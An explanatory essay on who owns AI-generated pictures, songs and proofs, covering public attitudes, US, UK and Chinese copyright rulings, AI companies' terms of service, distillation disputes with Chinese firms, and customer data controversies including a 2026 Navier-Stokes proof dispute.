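Fast and colleagues also described cases in which one person copied another's music, painting, medical work or engineering without permission. Depending on the field, between 48% and 58% would allow the copying. This rose to between 62% and 73% if the copier named the original creator, though credit does not make such copying legal in the United States. Darcy, Karabegovic and Mercier (2026) trace these judgments to reputation. In their experiments with plagiarism stories, small changes in who wrongly gained or lost credit significantly shifted moral judgments.

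If people cared only about credit, they would have little reason to object to AI companies owning what their models produce, because companies do not usually claim to have made their customers' images. They would object mainly to users who post generated images as their own work. This could help explain why a third of the exhibition's participants were content to give the company commercial rights. It does not explain why some artists object to corporate profit, since crediting them would not stop companies from profiting.

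People also become attached to what they make. Lima and colleagues cite research in which people valued things they had made as highly as experts' work, and expected others to agree. In their own study, participants overrated their pictures in much the same way, but did not claim more authorship as a result. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) suggests why: people who give a model only a short prompt may not feel that the idea it returns is theirs, and contributing more can strengthen their sense of ownership.

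### A copied style

Suppose an illustrator spends a year learning to paint like Greg Rutkowski and then paints a dragon, while someone else gets a similar dragon by typing Rutkowski's name into an image generator. If labour is what matters, the illustrator has a much stronger claim to her picture. If credit is what matters, the two are alike, since either can choose whether to acknowledge Rutkowski. Rutkowski might resent both pictures, but his attachment to his style does not determine whether others may use it.

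In *AI Artists on the Stand*, Avery and Schuster had participants read about a company that had hired either a human designer or an AI art system to make advertisements. According to the University of Georgia's *AI art may lead to more lawsuits*, the advertisements copied only an artist's style, which is not usually enough for infringement, yet most participants who believed that AI had made them were ready to find the company liable. Avery and Schuster found a bias against AI-generated work in such disputes. Dislike of corporations cannot explain this bias, because a company was responsible in both versions. Concern about credit cannot explain it either, if the artist goes unnamed in both. The labour account does predict a difference, though participants may simply have distrusted the machine.

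Jovanovska, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Man, Machine, and Masterpiece*, interviewed two academic digital artists, each with 22 years' experience. One said that artists always borrow and imitate, and that feeding other people's work into a machine has "a similar effect". Both thought that a work belongs to the person who had the concept. One of them pointed out that Michelangelo had apprentices in the Sistine Chapel, and nobody credits the ceiling to them. The comparison doesn't fit the artists in the training data well, however, because the apprentices knew they were working for Michelangelo.

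### Millions of works

When an output draws on a vast number of pictures, each artist's claim becomes very small. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a similar problem for Locke when he asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or just loses the juice. In *One Artist's Personal Reflections on Methods and Ethics of Creating Mixed Media* (2022), an artist who had scraped an online shop's product photographs to generate alien plants wondered whether the shop was owed "fractional cents" for every image.

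If everyone whose work trained a model owned part of its output, each person's share would be tiny. One artist in the study by Jovanovska and colleagues would give 25% to 30% of the ownership to the people behind the training data. If a picture made with Stable Diffusion sold for $100 and $30 of that were split equally among the 600 million images that trained the model, each image would earn five millionths of a cent. Dividing the money by each image's influence on the picture would be fairer, but *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) describes tracing whose work is in a given output as nearly impossible.

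Crediting millions of artists for a picture would not restore any one artist's reputation, and few artists could feel attached to a picture in which they recognize nothing of their own. Artists have a much stronger claim as a group, because the model would not exist without their work. Lima's participants were rating a group, "the artists whose creations were used for training the AI model". Their answers support giving artists something collectively, but they do not show that people think any one of those artists owns part of a particular picture.

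### Two hundred prompts

A user who writes 200 prompts for one picture has done far more than the typical participant in the exhibition. *Examining the Challenges of Intellectual Property in AI-Generated Productions* (2026) sets out the case for such users, which is that choosing the words, refining them and picking the best result all take taste and effort. The public may be receptive to this argument. In *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*, Béchard and Kreiman surveyed 150 US residents. Most disliked the idea of AI-generated art but were open to it if an artist heavily guided the process.

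*The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) objects that a prompt is "merely an initial condition". The same words can produce a very different picture if the starting pattern of noise changes. On this view, the user's effort does not make the picture her creation, just as pulling a slot machine's lever 200 times does not make the jackpot the player's creation.

Whether prompting resembles gambling depends on what the user does between attempts. *What Makes Creation Human?* distinguishes being able to produce a result from being able to judge why it belongs in the work. A user who rejects a picture because the light is wrong, and changes her next request to fix it, is exercising that judgment. A user who repeats the same words until something pretty turns up has done little more than choose, even if she enters just as many prompts.

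Jovanovska and colleagues built a mock system, ArtSplit, to see how artists would react to having ownership divided by measured contributions. One version gave the artist 30% of the ownership for the prompt and 15% for refining the picture, and gave the AI the other 55%. The researchers chose these figures to provoke discussion. They concluded that measuring contributions this way does not fit how artists understand their own intentions and control.

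A user who writes 200 prompts to make a picture will probably feel that it is hers, but that feeling doesn't establish ownership. Her work does strengthen her claim against the company, which supplied the same model throughout, but not against the artist Greg Rutkowski if she used his name in every prompt.

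## Who owns model outputs in law and in contracts

The company that runs an image generator has a weak claim to copyright in the pictures its customers make. American, British and Chinese law differ on whether a customer can have the copyright, but none of them plainly favours the company. Most large companies also use their contracts to give up any rights they might have. But because they run the models, they still have considerable control over what customers can do with pictures that the contract describes as the customer's.

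### Thaler's machine

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, tried to register copyright in *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture produced by a program he had built called the Creativity Machine. He named the machine as the author, and the US Copyright Office refused. The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld the refusal in 2025, according to Bomboy's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) quotes the requirement that a work be "authored in the first instance by a human being".

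The case is a poor guide to most generated pictures. Thaler maintained that the machine had worked on its own, and according to Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* he waived the argument that he was the author. The judges therefore never had to decide how much a person must contribute to count as an author. Nearly everyone who uses an image generator types at least a few words, and they need to know whether those words are enough.

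Thaler asked the Supreme Court whether copyright can cover works made "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". On March 2, 2026, the Court declined to hear the appeal and gave no reasons. IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026) reports that the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Court, had urged the justices to turn the case down, while people on both sides of the debate had asked them to clarify the law. Knobbe Martens, a law firm, thinks the refusal "essentially applies this principle nationwide". But a refusal to hear a case doesn't decide the legal question, and Morgan Lewis points out that the Court could still take up human authorship in a later case. The distinction makes little difference to someone who wants to register a picture, because the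 whole country has one Copyright Office.

The human authorship requirement excludes AI companies as well as machines. Companies own many copyrights, often because the law treats an employee's work as the employer's from the start (work made for hire), but a human employee still has to make the work. An AI company could argue that its engineers authored everything their model produces. But the engineers know even less than the user about what any one picture will show, so their argument is weaker than the user's.

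### How much control a prompt gives

In January 2025, the second part of the Copyright Office's report on AI addressed whether ordinary users can hold copyright in AI output. About half of the more than 10,000 comments the Office had received were about whether such output can have copyright, according to Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability*. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) states that copyright can protect the output only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements". The Office thought existing law was enough, as Privacy World's *Copyrighting AI-Generated Works Requires Sufficient Human Control Over the Expressive Elements* (2025) notes, so it saw no need for Congress to act.

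The US Copyright Office tested a prompt to show why prompting usually isn't enough for copyright. It asked a generator for a picture of a cat in a robe and compared the result with the request. Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* lists the details the program added, including the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression, the clothes under the robe and a misplaced human hand. The Office concluded that prompting alone doesn't give a person enough control over the result, and it rejected the argument that repeated prompting changes this. A user who writes 200 prompts for one picture would get no copyright from them, however much taste they required.

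This reasoning is open to challenge, because photographers get copyright in their photographs without choosing the shape of every cloud. The usual answer is that a photographer can see the scene and decide where to stand before she presses the button, whereas the person who asked for a cat found out about the hand only after the image was made. But a user with enough experience of a particular program can predict a fair amount of its output, and at some point the difference becomes one of degree.

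The Office still allows copyright protection in several cases. An author keeps her copyright if she uses AI as an assisting tool. If she uploads her own drawing and it remains visible in the output, she keeps her rights in what she drew. She can also gain rights by arranging generated material creatively. Copyright therefore often covers only part of a work. Suno, an American company whose program generates songs, tells customers in *Can I register my songs with my region's copyright office?* that they hold copyright in lyrics they wrote unaided, but that it cannot guarantee the Office will register the song. A rival might be free to reuse the tune, but not to reprint those lyrics.

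### Britain and China

Britain has had a copyright rule for works without a human author since 1988. RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI* quotes section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act, under which the author is whoever made the "arrangements necessary" for creating the work. Stephenson Harwood's *UK government publishes report and impact assessment on copyright* explains that this copyright runs for a shorter term than usual.

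Of the rules in the three countries, this one is the most favourable to AI companies, because its wording doesn't rule out the developer as the author. A developer collects the training data, trains the model and runs the servers, and no customer could produce anything without those arrangements. A company could therefore hold copyright in millions of pictures its staff had never seen. RPC, a law firm, thinks the author will usually be whoever enters the prompt. That seems the better reading, because the user arranges for the particular picture to be made, using a model the developer has provided. The British government has accepted that the section is unclear for AI material, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Report on Copyright and AI Concludes More Evidence Is Needed*.

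The section is also hard to reconcile with the rest of copyright law. British law requires a work to be original, and courts now understand originality as something an author contributes, so a work with no human author would seem to fail the test. *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* notes that some respondents to the government's consultation pointed out this contradiction. The UK Government did not try to resolve it in its March 2026 report. According to SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright*, the government found minimal evidence that anybody uses the protection and thinks it should be removed unless evidence of its value emerges. A commentary on Mondaq observes that the government made no firm commitment to removal, and the section was still in force that spring. If Parliament repeals it, developers and users will both lose this possible route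 to claiming a purely generated picture.

A Chinese court reached the opposite result from the US Copyright Office on what looks like the same kind of picture. In February 2023, Li Yunkai used Stable Diffusion to make a photorealistic image of a young woman and posted it on the social media platform Xiaohongshu as "Spring Breeze Brings Tenderness". *Authorship was attributed to plaintiff who is the user of AI tool* (Tse, 2024) reports that a blogger, Liu Yuanchun, used the image in an article without permission, and that Li sued. The Beijing Internet Court ruled for Li that November. It held that copyright protected the image and that Li, who had prompted it, was the author, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Beijing Internet Court Grants Copyright to AI-Generated Image for the First Time*.

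The judges found "a certain degree of intellectual investment" in how Li chose the prompts, set the parameters and designed the final picture. The Decoder's *Beijing Internet Court grants copyright to AI-generated image* reports that Liu had to apologize publicly and pay 500 yuan, about $70. The American test is how far a person controls the result, while the Beijing judges gave more weight to effort and judgment, which is closer to the argument devoted users make for themselves. This was a single court's decision, and Lin, a legal scholar at Maastricht University, notes that it departs from the prevailing academic view. It also protected only the user, and the illustrators and photographers whose pictures had trained Stable Diffusion had no part in the dispute between Li and Liu.

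### What the companies promise

The terms of service that customers accept can grant or withhold rights that copyright law leaves open. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), users own the output as between themselves and the company, and OpenAI assigns them all its "right, title, and interest, if any, in and to Output". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) contain nearly the same assignment but make it conditional on the user's compliance with the rest of the terms. Under Google's *Terms of Service* (2026), Google transfers no rights and promises only that it "won't claim ownership" of original content that people generate with its services.

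Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026) make customers the owners of their images "to the fullest extent possible under applicable law", but a company with more than $1 million a year in revenue, or anyone who works for one, must pay for the Pro or Mega plan to own them. ConductAtlas' *Suno Terms of Service*, a page that tracks changes to Suno's terms, quotes a clause from September 2026 that assigns Suno's rights only to subscribers on its paid plans, Pro and Premier.

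| | Who gets the output | Free and paying users | What the company may do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The user | Same ownership | Improve its services and train models; users can opt out of training |
| Anthropic | A user who keeps to the terms | Same ownership | Much the same, but it still trains on rated conversations and those flagged for safety review |
| Google | Google does not claim it | Same in the general terms | Use content to run and improve services and develop new ones |
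| Midjourney | The user, with the exception for larger businesses | Price of the plan matters for larger businesses | Copy, adapt, distribute and sublicense it forever |
| Suno | Pro and Premier subscribers | Free users get personal, non-commercial use and must credit Suno | Use what people submit, under a permanent licence |

So four of the five companies do the opposite of what people fear, at least for ordinary customers. Suno comes closest to the fear, though its explanations conflict. On one help page, which predates the September terms, Suno wrote of songs made on the free plan that "we retain ownership", and described subscribers as the owners of theirs. On another page, *Do I own the copyrights to songs I made?*, Suno told customers that even with commercial rights they are generally not the owner, because Suno generated the song. Terms.Law's *Suno AI Music Rights* adds that the free-plan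 clause in the terms never expressly gives Suno ownership of every song.

At OpenAI and Google, customers who pay more mostly get benefits other than ownership. OpenAI's *Business terms* give business customers ownership of their output in the same wording that applies to everyone else, but its *Service terms* (2026) also cover customers who build on its models against claims that the output infringes somebody's rights, with exceptions. Google uses material from developers on its unpaid plan to improve its products, but not material from paying developers, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*. Under Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, schools own the outputs, and the company may not train on their content from the service. Companies are more likely to use the data of individuals on free plans.

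Midjourney keeps a broader licence than the other companies do. It won't dispute that a customer owns her pictures, but its licence to use them is permanent, irrevocable and free of charge, and continues even if she cancels. Midjourney could print one of her pictures on T-shirts and owe her nothing. Other users can also see and remix her pictures by default. Only the more expensive plans include a "stealth" setting, under which Midjourney promises to make its best efforts not to publish them.

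### Rights "if any"

The phrase "if any" makes these assignments resemble a quitclaim deed, in which a seller transfers whatever interest she has in a house without promising that she has one. Such a deed can be valid and still transfer nothing. Likewise, if American law recognizes no copyright in a picture, OpenAI has none to assign, and the customer receives none.

The clause is still useful, because OpenAI could hardly demand royalties from a customer whose picture had sold well. Where the output does have copyright, the clause would also transfer any share OpenAI held. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which apply to British customers, contain the same assignment. If a British judge decided that OpenAI had made the "arrangements" for a picture, the contract would be meant to pass the copyright to the user. Google's promise not to claim ownership is less useful here, because a customer who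 wants to sue a copier needs the copyright itself.

A contract between two parties cannot create a right against everyone else, so it does not bind a stranger who copies the picture from a website without agreeing to any terms. OpenAI also warns that other users may receive similar output, which its assignment to one customer does not cover. Two customers could each own nearly identical pictures of a dragon under their contracts, and in the United States neither could object to the other's.

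The same reasoning weakens Suno's statement that it retains ownership of free songs. If a song has no human author, Suno has no American copyright to retain. Suno can then only hold the free user to her promise not to sell the song. If she posts it publicly and someone else copies it, neither she nor Suno has a claim against the copier under American copyright law. Google doesn't need a licence for unprotected content, and its licence covers content only "if that content is protected by intellectual property rights".

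### One dragon, two countries

Suppose a freelance illustrator who earns far less than a million dollars a year asks an image generator for a wizard fighting a dragon and takes the first result unchanged. The table assumes that the picture doesn't imitate any existing work too closely and, for Britain, that section 9(3) is still in force and applies.

| | Who may sell the picture | Who may stop a copier |
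|---|---|---|
| US law, OpenAI's terms | The illustrator, and anyone else who has a copy | Nobody, through copyright |
| US law, Midjourney's terms | The illustrator, Midjourney, and anyone else who has a copy | Nobody, through copyright; Midjourney can ban a copier who has an account |
| UK law, OpenAI's terms | The illustrator and people she permits | The illustrator |
| UK law, Midjourney's terms | The illustrator, Midjourney, and people either of them permits | Probably the illustrator, but not if Midjourney licensed the use |

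According to the American rows, she can sell the picture but can't stop others from copying it. That may be enough for a client who wants one illustration for a blog, but a games company that plans to build a brand around the dragon would want to stop imitators. The company might pay her to repaint the dragon by hand, which would give it something to protect. The British rows look much better for her, but someone who copied the picture in Los Angeles would probably face American law, so she could lose most of her protection as soon as it went online.

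Midjourney's community guidelines forbid users to repost other people's creations publicly without permission. Someone whose work is reposted cannot easily enforce this rule herself, because the reposter's agreement with Midjourney gives no benefits to third parties unless it expressly provides for them. She could complain to Midjourney, but the company warns customers that if they get into a dispute with someone else, "we will not be involved".

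If she worked for a studio with $2 million in revenue and a cheaper plan, the exception for larger businesses would apply. In the United States the studio would lose no copyright, because there was none, but it could face a dispute with Midjourney. In Britain it could lose copyright, because it could no longer rely on the contract for any right that Midjourney held. It would have to show that its own employee made the arrangements.

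### Control without ownership

Customers depend on the company to generate new outputs, and it can cut off their access. Midjourney reserves the right to ban anyone "at any time, and for any reason", and its guidelines add, "We are not a democracy." It also tells customers not to "create any dependencies" on features of its service. Anthropic can change, suspend or discontinue its services without notice. OpenAI gives customers more protection. It lists grounds for closing an account, offers an appeal, gives 30 days' notice of a higher subscription price, and refunds prepaid services that it discontinues. In every case customers keep the outputs they have saved, but they may lose the ability to make more in the same style.

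In September 2026, Suno launched a new generation of models and announced that it would retire the old ones, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). A songwriter who had built a sound around an earlier model keeps her recordings, but she will not be able to generate matching ones once that model is retired. Someone who had downloaded a copy of Stable Diffusion could keep using the same model.

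The same month, Suno began to limit downloads. Its *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* sets the limits at seven in a lifetime for free users, 20 a month on Pro and 60 a month on Premier. More are for sale, and Premier subscribers who work in Suno's production software have no limit. Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Suno’s BMG licensing deal* reports that a subscriber may not release, sell or license a song until she has used a download on it, so she can nominally own a song that she may not yet put on Spotify.

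Suno's download limit will rarely affect most musicians, since 20 downloads a month comes to 240 songs a year. That fits Suno's stated aim of stopping "bad actors" from exporting music in bulk. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits subscribers downloads per month* traces the limits to Suno's settlement with Warner Music Group in November 2025. Suno's rival Udio went further after settling with Universal and disabled downloads altogether, under what Universal called a "walled garden". Naomi Klein blamed AI companies for such restrictions, but Universal, a record company that had objected to AI companies taking its music, asked for this one.

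All five companies also restrict what customers may build. OpenAI forbids using output to develop models that compete with its own, and Midjourney forbids using its services to develop competing products. Anthropic's ban on competing products extends to training AI models. Google's ban appears broader, because it covers using AI-generated content to develop any machine learning model, whether or not it competes with Google. According to ConductAtlas' summary, Suno's terms ban both competing products and the training of other AI systems. An illustrator who owns a thousand generated pictures can sell them, but she could be in breach of contract if she trains a small model on them, even though the companies trained their own models on other people's pictures.

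### Distillation

The ban on training has caused an international dispute over distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to respond in the same way. Companies do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The practice is contentious when the stronger model belongs to a competitor, because the competitor paid for the research that made the answers good.

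American complaints about Chinese firms go back to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people they linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's developer interface, according to Just Security. In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese firms of distilling their models on a large scale. The White House made a similar accusation that April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as companies get better at detecting distillation. PC Gamer's *White House's claims that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns* reports that the Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander".

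On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory on Chinese companies' distillation of frontier AI models. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the advisory as the government's most detailed public account so far. CyberScoop reports that the agencies counted billions of tokens (fragments of words) across millions of exchanges and considered distillation the core of the companies' strategy. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory also lists the models each company targeted and describes how the company disguised its requests.

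Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that the agencies accused DeepSeek of generating training data for its R1 model this way since late 2024, which would mean its claim to have needed very little computing power was false. They accused Moonshot of using data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. The agencies also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity. China rejected the advisory's claims the next day (Associated Press, 2026).

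If a Chinese developer bought access under terms like OpenAI's, it owned the answers it collected, at least between itself and OpenAI. Copyright would be little help to the American companies, since most of the answers have no human author. They must rely mainly on the contract, which is hard to enforce against a firm in Beijing that opened its accounts under other names. The contract also does not bind someone who gets the answers second-hand. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global that the American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law defines distillation clearly enough for a court to act on.

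Many people find the complaint hard to accept from companies that trained on books, pictures and articles without asking. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike, has called what the Chinese firms did "theft", and illustrators used the same word for Stable Diffusion. Merkley's objection to the word applies equally to both cases, since Anthropic still has Claude and Greg Rutkowski still has his paintings. Both worry about a cheaper imitation.

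The companies answer that the two cases differ in law. They defend their own training as fair use of material that anyone could read online, and object to distillation because the customer agreed not to do it and then hid what it was doing. The concealment is a real difference and makes the distillers look worse. The agreement is a weaker distinction because it mostly reflects who had lawyers. Rutkowski put his pictures on a public website and never had the chance to make Stability accept any terms. Google's terms now forbid automated collection where its web pages carry machine-readable instructions against it, but artists had trouble getting anyone to notice that kind of opt-out.

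The distillers also paid for access, at least where they used ordinary paid accounts. At $10 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $100,000, which is far less than the cost of developing a leading model but more than Stability paid Rutkowski. People can consistently condemn both training on artists' work and distillation if they think consent matters, or defend both if they think learning from any available material is fine. The companies' position is more awkward, because they have to argue that anyone may learn from a painting with a living author but not from a chatbot's answer, which has no author. Their contracts let them forbid distillation by their own customers. If their lobbying led to a general law against distillation, it would also bind people who never agreed to those contracts, and it would give AI companies a power over what their models produce that copyright law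 has so far not given them.

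## Disputes over AI companies' claims on their users' work

The terms of service that give customers their outputs also give companies rights over what customers put in, such as recordings, client work and unpublished research. Unlike Stability, which had no contract with the illustrators whose pictures it used, a software company has a contract with every customer, and most customers accept it without reading it. Several times since 2023, customers have found a clause that seemed to let the company use their work for AI training, and the company has replied that it had no such plan.

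### Zoom, Adobe and WeTransfer

The video-call company Zoom rewrote its terms in March 2023. Few people noticed until August, when the technology site Stack Diary drew attention to them. Many users concluded that Zoom was training AI on their meetings, including medical appointments and calls with lawyers. The terms came close to permitting that. Customers still owned their content but gave Zoom a perpetual licence to use it for purposes including machine learning and artificial intelligence. Zoom's chief product officer, Smita Hashim, replied that the company did not train on audio, video or chat without the customer's consent. Critics were not satisfied, because the "customer" was whoever ran the account, and everyone else on the call could only accept the decision or leave. Within days Zoom changed the terms again and ruled out such training altogether. Its chief executive, Eric Yuan,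 blamed a failure in the company's internal process.

In June 2024, Adobe required Photoshop users to accept updated terms to keep working, including one that let it view their content through "both automated and manual methods". Designers feared that Adobe's staff would look at confidential work for clients and that the company would train its image generator, Firefly, on it. The viewing clause was mostly about screening files for illegal material, and Adobe had barely changed it. But a separate licence let the company reproduce and modify customers' work to operate and improve its services, which arguably include Firefly. Adobe answered that it had never trained Firefly on customers' files and did not claim to own them, and by June 18 it had written both points into the contract. It kept an exception for pictures submitted to Adobe Stock, its image marketplace, which had supplied much of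 Firefly's training data. Some Stock contributors had already complained that they never agreed to AI training when they uploaded their pictures.

In July 2025, the file-transfer service WeTransfer announced new terms that illustrators, writers and musicians took to mean it would train AI on their files or sell them to someone who would. The terms mentioned improving machine learning models, but only those that help with content moderation. They also gave WeTransfer a broad licence to modify and commercialize users' files without paying them. WeTransfer replied that it did not use AI on customers' files or sell them to anyone. It removed the reference to machine learning and narrowed the licence before the terms took effect.

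Customers in these disputes were more accurate about what the contracts permitted than about what the companies were doing. Nobody showed that Zoom, Adobe or WeTransfer had trained a generative model on private files. But customers have good reason to go by the contract, because they can't see what happens on a company's servers, and a later owner could use rights that the current one doesn't use. The Italian company Bending Spoons had bought WeTransfer only the year before. All three companies gave way quickly, and it must have mattered to Zoom and WeTransfer that customers could switch to a rival in minutes.

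### A share in customers' discoveries

In January 2026, OpenAI seemed to become the first of these companies to ask for a share of what its customers made. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in a blog post about the company's future revenue that "licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created". Under outcome-based pricing, customers pay for results rather than for how much they use the model. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Friar gave drug discovery as an example. The Information reported her suggestion that OpenAI could take a "license to the drug that is discovered" with its technology, and its headline was about taking a cut of customers' discoveries.

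Many people thought this applied to them. Armstrong wrote in the newspaper column *OpenAI's real IP play* that they heard "OpenAI taking a cut of your ideas" and assumed the rest. But OpenAI's standard terms assign the output to the user and reserve no royalty. To get a share in a drug, OpenAI would have to negotiate a separate contract with whoever was developing it. Such contracts are common in the pharmaceutical industry, where small firms that find a promising molecule often take a royalty on later sales instead of a large upfront fee.

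Kevin Weil, then a senior OpenAI executive working on science, replied on X that Friar had been referring to large organizations interested in licensing or partnerships based on intellectual property, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*. He added that "that's not something we're doing today". Any future deal would be a custom agreement with a company and would not affect individual users. OpenAI did not need to change its terms, because they had never contained a claim to users' discoveries. It does not appear to have announced such an agreement since, although drug companies often keep contract details private.

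Weil's answer addresses the fear that OpenAI will claim a novelist's plot or a student's business idea, but it is less reassuring about the bargaining power of the companies that might sign. A large drug maker can ask Anthropic or Google for a better offer, while a small biotechnology firm that has built its research around one model would find it expensive to leave. Armstrong thinks this dependency matters more than who owns the prompts. By his figures, about 95% of OpenAI's users pay nothing, so the company is under pressure to find other revenue, and it can change its prices and terms once customers rely on it. The price war among AI developers counts against this forecast. But if a dependent customer reluctantly agreed to a royalty, the agreement would still be a contract between consenting parties, and would be much harder to challenge than a hidden clause.

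### The Navier–Stokes proof

The most serious dispute so far began in September 2026 and concerned a mathematical proof, which nobody can own the way a company owns a drug patent. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The official problem has four versions. A solver can prove that singularities never form (versions A and B) or find a case in which one does (C and D). In C and D, the solver may apply a smooth outside force to the fluid.

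OpenAI published a proof of C and D on September 8. Its paper, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), describes the flow as a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks, while its total energy stays finite. An unreleased model produced the proof by working as a group of about 10,000 AI agents. The proof passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies every step of an argument.

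Quanta Magazine reported that the announcement came 12 hours after one by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. He and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had shown that a smooth force can produce a singularity in the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity (a fluid's internal friction). They had worked privately, with help from both companies' models, and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project.

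The two sides' accounts give this order of events:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 15 | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain their Euler result, by Buckmaster's account |
| August 28 | OpenAI begins training the new model |
| September 1 | OpenAI hears rumours that two Millennium Prize problems have fallen, and sets the model to work on all the open ones |
| September 5 | The agents reach a Navier–Stokes proof, about 88 hours after the first of them started |
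| September 6 | The Lean check finishes; OpenAI contacts the pair, and Buckmaster speaks twice with Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team |
| September 7 | Buckmaster publishes the Euler result and a statement about the calls |
| September 8 | OpenAI publishes its proof and its own account |

Many people took Buckmaster's statement to mean that OpenAI had looked at a customer's private drafts and used them to overtake him. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week*, a collection of posts from those days, includes a popular one that reduced the story to a professor's logs, a leaked rumour and a model that used "his exact approach". But Buckmaster had written that he was "not accusing anyone of anything" and did not know what the model had done or whether his data had played a part.

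Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the smooth-force approach only after it heard about the pair's work. He said that when he asked whether the company had trained the model on their Codex sessions, he was told that it did not look up user data, and that when he asked again about training he got no answer. He also alleged that Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship because Alpöge worked for Anthropic, and that Bubeck replied "Why would you ruin your career?" when Buckmaster threatened to go public.

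TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports Bubeck's different account of the calls alongside Buckmaster's. Bubeck denied ever asking to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work. He said they had discussed having Buckmaster lead a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and he had thought it inappropriate for a rival's employee to be an author of that rewrite. He apologized for the remark about Buckmaster's career, calling it an "extremely poor choice of words". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed him. No one else has a record of the calls, so outsiders can't tell which version is right. Both accounts could be honest if Buckmaster took a comment about a future paper as a demand to drop his co-author from a shared achievement.

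### Did the drafts matter?

The pair's work could have influenced OpenAI through a rumour, through someone reading their drafts, or through training. OpenAI admits to the rumour; Altman wrote that the company had heard Anthropic's models had solved a major problem and that "we were curious if ours could do it too". Even a rumour that reveals no mathematics is useful, because it suggests which problem is worth millions of dollars of computing. It would be far more useful if it also revealed that the pair were using a smooth force.

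OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before publication, and wrote that "no specific user data was accessed in order to solve this problem". Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, added that the model ran without live web access. No evidence contradicts these claims, but outsiders cannot check them without the agents' logs.

Both sides have used the proofs as evidence. Altman wrote that "the approaches appear to be different", and for the Euler equations that is clearly right, since OpenAI's agents found a singularity without any outside force. The difference is less clear for the Navier–Stokes proof. Bubeck told reporters that it followed a method similar to the pair's, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Alpöge's first impression was that it looked closer to another Euler proof the two had than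 to the one they had published. That supports Altman as far as the published paper goes, but a customer would worry most about similarity to a proof still in the pair's files. Alpöge's comment is weak evidence, though, because he was joking as he wrote and had only begun to read.

The similar method is weaker evidence of copying because it could be found outside the pair's drafts. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach over several years in published work, which OpenAI's paper cites, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. The agents also didn't need a tip to consider an outside force, because versions C and D of the official problem allow one, and OpenAI says it gave all four versions to different groups of agents. However, Buckmaster says almost nobody else he knew of was attacking the prize problem this way.

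Buckmaster had a stronger case when he objected to Bubeck's description of the proof as the work of a model with "very little human input". By OpenAI's own account, staff moved agents over from other problems, gave them the Euler proof to build on, and used Codex to pass the best insights from one group to another. Staff did more directing than mathematics, and Bubeck says that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, but they still did much more than give the model the problem.

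### How conversations become training data

OpenAI considered an effect from training unlikely, but could not rule out that "de-identified data" (data stripped of personal details) from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. How much this matters depends on which accounts the pair used and their settings, because OpenAI treats individual and business customers in opposite ways.

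OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that the company may train on what people type into its services for individuals, including ChatGPT and Codex, unless they opt out. It does not train on data from its business products, or from the interface developers use to build on its models, unless the customer opts in. A mathematician who uses her university's business plan therefore doesn't need to change her settings to keep her work out of training, but she does need to opt out if she uses a personal subscription, even one paid for with her research funds.

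The opt-out has several gaps:

- It applies to new conversations, so it comes too late for a draft she pasted in the month before.
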